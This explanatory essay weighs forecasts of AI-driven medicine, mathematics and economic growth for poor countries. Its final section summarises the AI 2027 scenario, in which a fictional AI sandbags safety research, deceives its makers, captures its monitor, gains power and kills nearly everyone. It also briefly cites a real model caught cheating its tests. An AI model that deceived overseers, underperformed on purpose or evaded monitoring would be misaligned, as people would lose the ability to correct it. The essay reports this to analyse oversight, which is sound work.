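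In China, regulators have conditionally approved Mprosevir, a treatment for mild to moderate COVID-19 in adults. *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*, an article in the state-run Global Times, relays the account of Westlake University, which helped develop the drug. The scientists began with a library of 49 billion compounds, each identified by a DNA tag. Laboratory screening reduced these to just over 100 candidates, and an AI model cut them to nine within days. Six of the nine performed well in further tests. AI also helped the team improve the chosen molecule over the next two years.

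Whether a drug counts as AI-discovered depends on how much of the work AI must do. Mprosevir counts if it is enough for AI to narrow a list and refine a molecule. If AI must choose the target and design the molecule, rentosertib appears to be the most advanced example, and it is years from approval.

AI-designed drugs also fail. The pipeline tracker lists one whose developers dropped it in phase 1 and another that failed in phase 2a. Too few have reached late trials to show whether they succeed more often than other drugs. A higher success rate could matter more than the months AI saves in the laboratory.

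### Why ten times faster discovery doesn't mean ten times faster medicine

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a drug takes four years to discover and six to test. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the four years shrink to 0.4 and the total falls from 10 years to 6.4. The whole process is then about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant discovery would leave six years of testing, so the gain could never exceed 10/6, or about 1.7. In general, if discovery takes a fraction f of the total and AI speeds it up k times, the overall gain is

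1 / (1 − f + f/k).

In this example f is 0.4 and k is 10.

The remaining delay matters a good deal in a ten-year scenario. With six years of testing, scientists would have to start work on a drug within the first 3.6 years for it to reach patients by the end of the decade. If testing took one year, as Amodei hopes it will for very effective drugs, they could start as late as 8.6 years in.

The number of new drugs depends on how many enter trials and how many of those succeed. According to rough FDA figures in the pipeline tracker, about 70% of drugs get through phase 1, 33% through phase 2 and 25 to 30% through phase 3. Multiplying these rates suggests that about 6% get through all three. The table shows what would happen if companies started trials of 100 drugs every year and regulators approved every drug that passed phase 3, once the number of drugs in each phase had stabilized.

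| Illustrative change | Years from start to approval | New drugs a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 |
| Discovery is ten times faster, but no more drugs enter trials | 6.4 | 6 |
| The success rate doubles | 10 | 12 |
| Ten times as many drugs enter trials | 10 | 60 |
| All three | 6.4 | 120 |

Faster discovery alone makes each drug available sooner but doesn't increase the number of drugs. Amodei's forecast assumes that more drugs are tested in parallel, which increases the number without shortening any patient's wait.

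But running more trials in parallel requires more patients. In this example, 23 drugs reach phase 3 each year. If each trial needs 1,000 patients, companies have to recruit 23,000 a year. Ten times as many drugs would require 230,000, along with more doctors and hospitals to run the trials. Some rare diseases don't have enough patients for even a few trials at once.

With a higher success rate, more of those patients would be testing drugs that work. Of the 100 drugs, about 47 fail in phase 2, more than in either of the other phases, often because blocking the chosen target doesn't help people with the disease. That makes the choice of TNIK as a target more interesting than the 18 months. If AI could reliably pick targets that matter in humans, companies would waste far fewer trials. Rentosertib's phase 3 results will provide some evidence of whether it can, but one drug's result can't establish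 a success rate.

### Mathematics, where nobody has to wait for cells to grow

Amodei argues that biology lacks talented researchers more than it lacks money or time. Mathematics is a cleaner test of what extra talent can do, because it requires no patients and a computer can check some of the answers. The checking usually relies on Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof.

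Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, posed more than a thousand problems, and 652 were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, picked 68 that he considered especially difficult and interesting. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

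Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample, which took 15 hours and cost $218, and proved another for $247. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, it solved five problems in total, using more than $220,000 of computing. It also made 172 attempts at most of the remaining problems and solved none of them.

The two-out-of-68 score probably understates what Astra could prove in ordinary mathematical language. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, which can take more work than finding the idea. Epoch AI cites an earlier OpenAI proof that filled 18 pages but needed 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

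By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release. This is a big change in two months, but the total isn't directly comparable with Astra's score because OpenAI used a different model and didn't work within Epoch AI's limits.

In that release, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that they cover 372 families of results and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that a single AI agent produced nearly all of the results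 from a single prompt. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model solved about 9% of them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, which would make that figure much more informative.

### How far mathematicians have checked the manuscripts

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. One had a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on it. The company also revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. By late November about 42% of the main results had Lean versions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, some possibly serious, among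 those without a Lean proof.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found solutions that other people had already published.

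Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formally verified proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician found it overwhelming just to read the list of abstracts, which runs to about 40 pages. Melissa Lee of Monash University says a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

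Mathematicians disagree about the value of OpenAI's release. Michael Douglas of Harvard thinks it began a new era for the subject. The Association for Human Mathematics called it a display of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. But the objections to how OpenAI published the work don't make the proofs wrong. If half of the results without Lean proofs turned out to be wrong and all the others were right, about 70% of the total would still be correct, a very large amount of new mathematics for one release.

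This supports Amodei's view that a shortage of talent can hold a field back. It also shows how quickly a new shortage appears, because the model produced results faster than experts could judge them, even in a field where computers do part of the checking. Medical ideas have to be tested in experiments or trials, so a similar number of ideas about cancer would create a much longer backlog.

### Disputes over who made the discovery

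A month before the manuscripts, OpenAI claimed a bigger result. It said an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe three-dimensional fluid flow, can break down in finite time. There is a million-dollar prize for settling the question. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the dispute that followed over unpublished research by outside mathematicians. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

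Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (September 2026) that Anthropic credited its model Claude with helping to find a previously unknown system of enzymes, the proteins that drive chemical reactions in cells. Such discoveries can be important, since CRISPR gene editing also came from enzymes in bacteria. But a research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026).

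According to the Copenhagen group, Claude benefited from years of other people's work. It may still have contributed something the group had missed. Nobody can calculate how much time Claude saved without knowing how much longer the researchers would have needed on their own. The case is weak evidence that AI can make discoveries independently and somewhat better evidence that it can help researchers make them.

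These disputes could also slow science. If researchers fear that an AI company will use their unpublished findings, they may stop sharing them with its models. The models would then lose some of their most useful information, especially in biology, where many of the important facts are not yet published.

### Why developers restrict biological help

The knowledge needed to stop a virus overlaps with the knowledge needed to make one more dangerous. A vaccine designer wants to know which mutations would let a virus escape the immune system, and someone building a weapon would want to know the same thing. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) warns that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company nevertheless judged that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological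 weapons.

Developers therefore train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they run filters that block suspicious conversations. They can also reserve less restricted versions for people whose identity and work they have checked. These measures hinder some legitimate research, because dangerous requests are rare and often look like ordinary ones.

If 100 of a million questions about viruses came from people who want a weapon, a filter that catches 95% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 2% of the others would stop 95 dangerous questions and about 20,000 harmless ones. Developers might reasonably accept that trade if even one of the 95 could have led to a pandemic, but blocking harmless questions can still stall a scientist's experiment halfway through.

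Checking researchers in advance reduces false alarms, but it takes time and tends to favour well-known institutions over new laboratories and scientists working alone. Vaccine developers may also trigger filters much more often than Alzheimer's researchers. Amodei is most confident in his medical predictions about infectious disease, so tight restrictions would weaken his scenario in one of its strongest areas. Loose restrictions would make a deliberate epidemic more likely, and such an epidemic would kill far more people than a delayed vaccine would for most diseases.

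### Which steps have sped up

AI has shortened the search for drug molecules. Insilico's figure of 18 months and the few days reported for cutting Mprosevir's candidates from over 100 to nine both come from interested parties, but they describe work that AI plausibly does well. It is still unknown whether AI also chooses better drug targets. Mathematics provides stronger evidence that AI can speed up discovery when the main thing missing is ideas.

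Clinical testing has hardly sped up. In February 2023, the FDA gave rentosertib orphan status, which encourages companies to develop drugs for rare diseases. The first patient in the phase 3 trial took the drug more than three and a half years later, and approval is probably at least another three years away. Most of this time is spent recruiting patients, treating them and waiting to see how their lungs respond.

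Mprosevir went from the discovery of the candidate to the end of its clinical trials in three and a half years, probably in large part because of the disease it targets. People with mild COVID-19 usually recover within weeks, so researchers soon learn whether a treatment has helped. They need much longer to learn whether a drug for lung fibrosis works, and would need longer still for a drug to prevent dementia.

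AI designed rentosertib quickly, but patients may not get it even if it is approved. The existing fibrosis drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, will soon lose their patents and become cheaper. An expert cited in Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* expects them to be hard to displace despite their side effects and limited benefits. Rentosertib would have to be good enough to justify its price.

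## Whether the gains would reach poor people and poor countries

Amodei is less confident that AI will end poverty than that it will cure diseases, because a clever inventor can find ways around missing data, while an economy depends on what millions of people are willing to do. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. He writes that it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched the rich countries and did little for the poor ones.

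### The hope of 20% growth

Amodei's "dream scenario" is for developing countries' economies to grow by 20% a year. Half of this growth would come from better economic decisions, with help from "AI finance ministers and central bankers". The other half would come from new technology spreading by itself, as mobile phones did in Africa without charity. He presents this as a goal and doesn't expect it to happen by default.

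An income of $2,000 that grows by 20% a year for ten years becomes

2,000 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ $12,400.

This is roughly China's income per person today, which Amodei says sub-Saharan Africa would reach in five to ten years. After five years, however, the region's income per person would be only about $5,000. He also says that much of the rest of the developing world would overtake today's United States. To reach the US level of about $75,000 in ten years, a country would need to start at about $12,100, which is more than India or Indonesia has now. His growth rate is also for total GDP, and Africa's population grows by about 2.5% a year, so income per person there would reach about $9,700 after ten years.

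Even so, this would be far faster than almost anything on record. Amodei cites the growth of about 10% a year that several East Asian economies kept up in the late twentieth century. Small countries that strike oil, such as Guyana since 2020, have grown by more than 20% a year for a few years, but most countries can't copy them. The table compares these rates with recent growth per person, using World Bank figures from *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026).

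| Growth per year | Example | $2,000 after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3% | Sub-Saharan Africa, 2016–2024 | $1,900 |
| 1.9% | United States, 2016–2024 | $2,400 |
| 5.3% | China, 2016–2024 | $3,400 |
| 10% | East Asia's fastest growth | $5,200 |
| 20% | Amodei's dream scenario | $12,400 |

Half of Amodei's rate would still be a huge achievement. China's rapid growth lifted 800 million people out of extreme poverty, about three quarters of the worldwide reduction over 40 years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Economic growth in low and middle income countries*.

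The AI finance minister is the weakest part of Amodei's plan. He points out that East Asian planners succeeded by getting a few big decisions right, such as promoting exports and not relying on natural resources, and he thinks AI could do at least as well. But governments can already read about those decisions. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* describes a school of economists who blame poverty on elites that profit from bad institutions. An official who owns a share in an import monopoly already knows that the monopoly is harmful, but he profits from it. Amodei acknowledges that corruption and poverty worsen each other, and that some governments will distrust an AI adviser.

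Amodei is more hopeful about health, partly because some measures need very little administration. A malaria vaccine that works after one dose would be much easier to deliver than treatment for every infection. Scientists could also release mosquitoes carrying a bacterium that stops them from spreading disease, or wipe the mosquitoes out with a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population. Within five to ten years of powerful AI arriving, Amodei would like poor countries to be healthier than rich countries are now.

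He worries that some people will refuse the new technology and fall further behind, perhaps forming an underclass. He doesn't want to force anyone, but he expects most people to accept it eventually, since individuals usually adopt useful technology. He says the technologies that stall are those that require a political decision, such as nuclear power. Gene drives also require one, because nobody can release a gene drive for only the villagers who agree to it. They may therefore be among the hardest measures to get approved, even though they are the easiest to distribute.

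### What field trials have found

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average for the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the care. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, has given many of its officers a program called AI Consult. As an officer types notes into a patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the notes and warns of possible mistakes. Penda's earlier software relied on fixed decision trees and couldn't handle the variety of patients, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025).

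That paper is the first large study of AI Consult, which Penda and OpenAI ran together. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* reports that the study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the program. Fewer errors by clinicians don't necessarily mean that noticeably more patients get well, because many recover despite a mistake and others get worse despite perfect care.

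Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a later randomised trial that measured patient outcomes in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to have AI Consult and 51 to work without it, then counted the patients whose treatment failed within 14 days, as judged by experts.

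Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, but these rates aren't directly comparable because the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. At one clinic, the officers with AI saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another they saw 90 and 585. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The trial therefore found no clear benefit to patients, though it didn't rule out a modest one.

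The central estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Reliably detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 11,000 patients per group, according to the formula for trial size in the section on Amodei's medical forecast. This trial had fewer than half that many. Agweyu and colleagues say that a trial looking for modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions would need more than 100,000 patients.

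The notes did improve. Reviewers read 2,000 records and found that the odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were about 70% higher with AI. But in 1,000 cases where the program had issued its most serious warning, the officers fully followed its advice only a fifth of the time, even though experts rated about 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so.

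Fourteen days may also be too short to see some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer in Nairobi, Njeri, who credits AI Consult with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A diagnosis like this could matter for decades without changing the two-week figures. Penda's clinics already had regular audits, so there was less for AI to improve than in a badly run clinic. But a badly run clinic might make worse use of the program, and a trial in one private city network can't show which effect is larger.

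The evidence on schools is more encouraging but has bigger gaps. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a World Bank team's 2024 trial of AI tutoring at nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Over six weeks, pupils aged about 15 could attend twelve 90-minute English sessions after school. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, while teachers supplied the first prompts and kept them on task. The researchers picked participants by lottery from volunteers.

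Winning the lottery raised English scores by 0.24 standard deviations, enough to lift an average pupil above about 59% of the others. Scores in the school's own English exam, which covered the whole year, rose by 0.21. In other randomised education trials in low- and middle-income countries, the median gain in overall test scores is 0.10.

However, the pupils who lost the lottery got no extra lessons, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from up to 18 hours of additional supervised English. Only 64% of the winners and 50% of the losers took the final test, although the effect stayed positive when the researchers corrected for the missing pupils. Leaving out the largest school cut the effect on the total score from 0.31 to 0.16 and made it only marginally significant.

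De Simone and colleagues equate the gains with one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling, a figure that is high partly because pupils normally learn little in a year. They also project a gain of up to 2.2 standard deviations from a full school year of sessions, but this assumes that every session helps as much as the one before, which six weeks of data can't support. They cite a trial in Ghana in which pupils improved by 0.36 standard deviations after using an AI maths tutor on a phone for an hour a week, and one in Türkiye in which AI harmed learning when pupils relied on it too much.

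### How AI could close the route out of poverty

Even if AI improved every clinic and school, it could make it harder for a poor country to earn money. According to Dawn's *A tale of two paths and AI*, almost every country that succeeded economically in the past 50 years, apart from those rich in minerals, sold either factory goods or office services to richer countries. Textiles usually came first. Clothing factories need many workers and only simple machines, and even their badly paid jobs attract people who would otherwise live by subsistence farming, according to The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops*. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* attributes much of South Korea's rise to manufacturing with labour that cost a fraction of what it did in rich countries.

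Suppose that the labour in a shirt costs $10 in a rich country and $2 in a poor one, and that shipping costs $1. The poor country can sell the shirt for $7 less. If a robot in the rich country can do the same work for $2.50, that advantage disappears and a factory there has no reason to move abroad. Low wages may discourage firms in the poor country from buying robots themselves, but its exporters still have to compete with factories elsewhere that use them.

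Countries that export services could lose the same way. Suppose the staff of a call centre in Manila earn $5 million a year between them. If its American client replaces it with an AI service for $1 million a year, the client saves at least $4 million and the AI company receives $1 million. The Philippines loses $5 million in wages and the tax on them. The world becomes more productive, but none of the gain goes to the Philippines.

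Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that AI-driven automation could undo much of what developing countries have gained from world trade in the past half century. They argue that the new technologies tend to reduce the need for labour and natural resources, which are the main things many poor countries have to sell. They also expect a few winners to take most of the profits, which would favour rich countries. Amodei agrees that automation is a problem for countries that haven't industrialised yet, but leaves the solution to economists and policymakers.

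One reply is that AI will disrupt factories later than call centres. *The Next Great Divergence*, Philip Schellekens's (2025) slides on a report by the UN Development Programme (UNDP), cites research showing that present AI mainly affects work with words and information and leaves most manual jobs alone. This is true for now, but the delay would be short in Amodei's scenario, since he expects robots to follow powerful AI within a year or two.

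Poor countries might also find other things to sell. FII Institute (2026) proposes that they use AI to raise productivity in farming, mining and the processing of raw materials, and spend the export earnings on jobs in health, education and construction. There is plenty of useful work to do, since Africa alone faces a projected shortage of 6.1 million health workers by 2030. But the plan depends on governments collecting the money and spending it well. Amodei lists resisting dependence on natural resources among the decisions that made East Asia rich, and this plan would make such dependence harder to resist. *What can poor countries sell in the AI age* considers goods that AI can't easily produce elsewhere, including safaris, cocoa and geothermal power. Richer foreigners might well buy more of these, but not every country can supply them.

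The most hopeful reply is that poor countries have fewer office workers to displace. According to Dan Björkegren's *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, fewer than 10% of their workers do skilled knowledge work, compared with 41% in rich countries. Tools that help existing professionals therefore have less to offer there. AI that could do a professional's whole job might be more valuable in a country with hardly any doctors or engineers than in one with plenty. Poor countries might therefore gain more from the powerful AI in Amodei's scenario than from today's assistants, though it would also threaten their exports.

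### Whether the gap between countries would widen

UNDP's article on *The Next Great Divergence* compares AI with the industrial revolution. In 1800 most countries were poor and average incomes barely differed between regions. By 1900 the industrial powers were far ahead. UNDP fears a repeat because countries are starting from such different positions. AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. But in some rich countries two-thirds of people use it, while in many of the poorest only about 5% do, according to UNDP's page on the report.

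UNDP expects much less from AI than Amodei does. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) estimates that AI could add about 2 percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific. Over ten years this would leave incomes about 22% higher than otherwise, whereas the 20% annual growth in Amodei's forecast would multiply them by six. UNDP's estimate suggests that the AI already in use won't produce growth close to Amodei's figure, but it doesn't refute his forecast, which concerns different technology.

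Latham-Proença works out how much a delay would cost under assumptions closer to Amodei's. The calculation, made for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI eventually adds B to a country's yearly growth rate and that a poor country receives this boost D years late. Once the boost is complete in both cases, income without the delay is higher than income with it by a factor of

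e^(B × D).

In the central scenario, B is 16 percentage points and D is ten years, so the factor is e^1.6, or almost 5. The delay therefore leaves the poor country with about a fifth of the income it could have had.

Even with the delay, a country that starts at $2,000 would still reach about $10,000 after 25 years, compared with about $51,000 without it, under the model's other central settings, including ordinary growth of 2.5% a year. The 16 points depend on machines taking over every task. If they took over only half of the tasks people do now, B would be 5.7 points and the factor about 1.8.

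The reasons for the delay include costly equipment, scarce foreign currency, too few engineers, and low wages, which make replacing people less worthwhile. Latham-Proença bases the ten years partly on historical research showing that recent technologies reached poorer countries six to eight years late, and that those countries then used them less intensively. The less intensive use weakens Amodei's example of mobile phones, since owning a phone is very different from running a business on modern technology. The model may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that poor countries eventually get the full boost. A country that had lost its exports in the meantime might not be able to afford the machines.

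### The conditions that decide who benefits

The price of running AI is already a small obstacle. In the Kenyan trial, it cost about $0.04 per patient, compared with more than $3.70 for antibiotics. The AI group also spent about $0.15 less per patient on antibiotics. The $0.04 excludes computers, software and training. New drugs could be far more expensive, because a company with a patent can charge much more than it costs to make another pill.

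Electricity and internet access are harder to provide cheaply. About 600 million Africans have no electricity. The World Bank team chose schools that already had computer labs, but power cuts and internet failures still interrupted the lessons. Better-off pupils gained more from the sessions than poorer ones, some of whom had hardly used a computer before. Tutoring by phone would not need a lab, but it would reach fewer women than men in South Asia, where women are up to 40% less likely to own a smartphone.

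Language could exclude many of the same people. Clinical records in Kenya are in English, and the Nigerian pupils were studying English, so neither trial tested how well AI works for someone who speaks only Luo or Hausa. Agweyu and colleagues also warn that models learn mostly from data from rich countries' health systems, which may not match the diseases seen or the supplies available at a clinic in Africa.

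Even with good advice, a program that finds more illness will save few lives if most of the people it finds never get tests or medicine. In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers newly diagnosed 285 patients with high blood pressure, and 59 of them started treatment. The officers classified about 3,000 people as at risk of diabetes and tested 166. AI didn't noticeably improve either figure. Some patients may have had good reasons to wait, and the trial didn't establish why the others went without tests or treatment.

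Taxes will matter more if AI replaces a large share of the world's paid work. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei returns to the idea of a basic income and suggests funding it by taxing the relevant companies or capital gains. He writes mainly about the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based. The American government would have no obligation to share the revenue from such a tax with Kenya. The citizens' dividend in *AI 2040* raises the same question of which countries' citizens would be paid. Kenya could tax the AI services it buys from abroad, but its clinics might then have to pay more for them.

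Rich countries could afford to share the gains. Giving $1,000 a year to each of the 811 million people in extreme poverty would cost $811 billion. If the American economy, now worth about $30 trillion a year, grew by 18% in a year, the rate Latham-Proença eventually assumes in the central scenario, it would gain $5.4 trillion, and the payments would take about 15% of that. But $811 billion is nearly four times what rich countries gave in foreign aid in 2024, and poor countries would have little leverage to demand the money if nobody needed their workers any more.

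## AI 2027: a race that ends in extinction and a slowdown that ends in prosperity

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells two versions of a story that are identical until October 2027, when a committee votes on whether to keep using an AI system that may be deceiving its makers. Poverty ends in 2029 in both versions, but in one almost everyone dies in 2030, and in the other people go on to settle the solar system.

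Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote AI 2027 with a group that included Scott Alexander, a blogger who turned the group's forecasts into a readable story. They wrote it one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and started over many times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then looked for the most likely way that people could keep control from the same starting point.

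### How the AI comes to deceive its makers

The leading company in AI 2027 is OpenBrain, a fictional American company. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is a few months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research, and AI 2027 measures the effect with a multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that researchers improve their methods as much in one week as they would in three weeks without AI. The multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September.

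These numbers overstate the speed of AI progress as a whole. According to *AI 2027*, about half of normal progress comes from better methods and half from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. If the multiplier is m, total progress is therefore about

(m + 1) / 2

times as fast as before, or 5.5 times when m is 10. Extra programmers also help less than one might expect. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times human speed, and its methods improve only four times as fast, because experiments still take computing power.

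One of the improvements makes the AI much harder to supervise. Until 2027, OpenBrain's models reason by writing notes to themselves in English, which the staff can read, but each word or piece of a word carries only about 17 bits of information. The next model, Agent-3, instead passes back to itself long lists of numbers, which nobody can read but which can carry over a thousand times more information.

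Its successor, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human and is misaligned. AI 2027 attributes the misalignment to OpenBrain training Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest. Honesty training works only where somebody can check the answer, because elsewhere a convincing lie earns the same reward as the truth. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue its research, gain influence and avoid a shutdown, and it cares about people roughly as much as most people care about insects. It does nearly all its assigned work well, but it holds back on the research that might expose it and plans to make the next model loyal to Agent-4.

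The staff notice that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some safety research, which may mean it has been underperforming on purpose. Instruments that detect certain patterns in its network also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover more than its work requires. Neither observation is proof, and the instruments also give false alarms.

A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the press. The White House, already worried about OpenBrain's power, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The safety team asks the committee to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind.

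### If the committee votes to continue

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain lightly retrains it and the warning signs disappear, but Agent-4 continues to deceive the staff, more carefully than before. By November 2027 it has designed Agent-5, whose purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

Agent-5 gains authority without escaping or attacking anyone. Officials and generals give it more because it is the best adviser they have ever had. Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately avoid giving it magical powers of persuasion. They think the plot would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than an ordinary corporate lobbyist, because it tells people what they already want to believe. By their account, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could still have kept control.

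OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028. The American and Chinese AI systems each warn their own government about the other side's weapons, and both governments hand their systems control of factories and armies. By year's end the factories are making a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries agree to peace and replace their AI systems with Consensus-1, a jointly designed system that is supposed to serve everybody but is the product of a bargain between the two misaligned systems.

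Consensus-1 waits until it no longer needs people. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because they are in the way of its factories, and drones hunt down the survivors.

### If the committee votes to slow down

In the other ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 have been using to coordinate, so the copies now have to write to each other in English. The company also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times as many people with the relevant expertise.

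The researchers then isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and question each about its past research. Every version answers that the work is too complicated to explain, but when the researchers press for details, the answers contradict one another. This finally persuades OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down.

Its replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English, and OpenBrain doesn't train it to make its reasoning look good, because that might only teach it to hide bad intentions. Safer-1 makes research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but people can see how. They try many ways of training it, read each version's reasoning, and by January 2028 have a method that produces an aligned model, Safer-2. Safer-2 helps check a more powerful Safer-3, which designs the superintelligent Safer-4 in April.

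To make up for the lost time, the President has the five next-largest American AI companies close their projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's supply rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share.

The slowdown lasts only a few months before the President chooses to race for victory over China. Both countries build robot armies. China's AI is misaligned and secretly offers to sell out its own government. Safer-4 accepts the offer and reports the conversation to the White House. The two systems divide the resources of space between them, using a peace treaty as cover. In 2030 the two systems help protesters overthrow the Chinese government, and a world government forms under obvious American control.

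### The same cures in both worlds

AI 2027 describes the 2028 boom in almost the same words in both endings. In each, people lose their jobs but are happy to be replaced because the AI systems in government manage the change so well. Growth and tax revenue soar, and politicians become generous to the unemployed.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| New medicines arrive every week | Mid-2028 | October 2028 |
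| Disease | Cures for most diseases in 2029 | Cures for many diseases in 2029 |
| Poverty | Ends in 2029 | Ends in 2029, even in developing countries |
| Income without work | Luxurious basic income | Generous basic income |
| Relations between the US and China | Peace treaty in 2029 | Peace treaty in 2028 |
| What happens in 2030 | AI kills nearly everyone | People begin to settle the solar system |

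Both endings of AI 2027 have new medicines by early 2029, so someone living then could not use them to tell which ending was coming. If anything, the race ending looks slightly better at that point because its boom comes sooner. A misaligned AI that still needs people's permission has good reason to cure them. The gains are real, but they also earn the AI trust that it later exploits. In the race ending, people who had warned of disaster are ridiculed because every good month seems to prove them wrong.

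The gains aren't evidence that the AI is dangerous either, because an aligned AI would also cure people. A better test is whether people can still switch the system off and whether anyone other than the AI has checked its motives. In the race ending, the monitoring system is still running in 2028, but the AI it is supposed to watch has taken it over.

The medical dates are among the least believable parts of both endings. Amodei allows five to ten years for a century of medical progress, while Kokotajlo and colleagues have cures for most diseases within about two years of superintelligence. They mention that new drugs move through the regulator "excruciatingly" slowly, but a single year-long trial, like the one now testing rentosertib, would take up about half of that time. Later cures wouldn't prevent extinction in the race ending, though, because Consensus-1 could wait.

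AI 2027 explains even less about how poverty ends. In the slowdown ending, basic income and foreign aid eliminate it, but the scenario gives no reason why rich countries would pay. Earlier in the same ending, people in Africa, South America and the Middle East watch their regions become increasingly irrelevant.

### What the vote changes

The first difference is that in the slowdown ending, the committee acts before it has proof. It gets the proof only because it slows down, since the contradictory answers come from questioning that nobody would have carried out at full speed. A rule that a company must keep going until someone proves its AI is dangerous would therefore lead to the extinction ending. The opposite rule is also risky, because the warning signs could have been false alarms, and OpenBrain would then have given up its lead for nothing.

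The change to readable reasoning probably matters most. "AI 2027" says that if the first AI systems to automate research still think in mostly honest English, people will notice misalignment much more easily, and the whole story becomes more hopeful. It cites some real evidence, a case in which OpenAI's researchers caught a model cheating on its tests partly because it had written "let's hack" in its reasoning. But a company that switches to readable reasoning gives up speed, so it will be tempted to switch back, as OpenBrain does within months. People can't read Safer-3's reasoning, and have to trust Safer-2 to read it for them.

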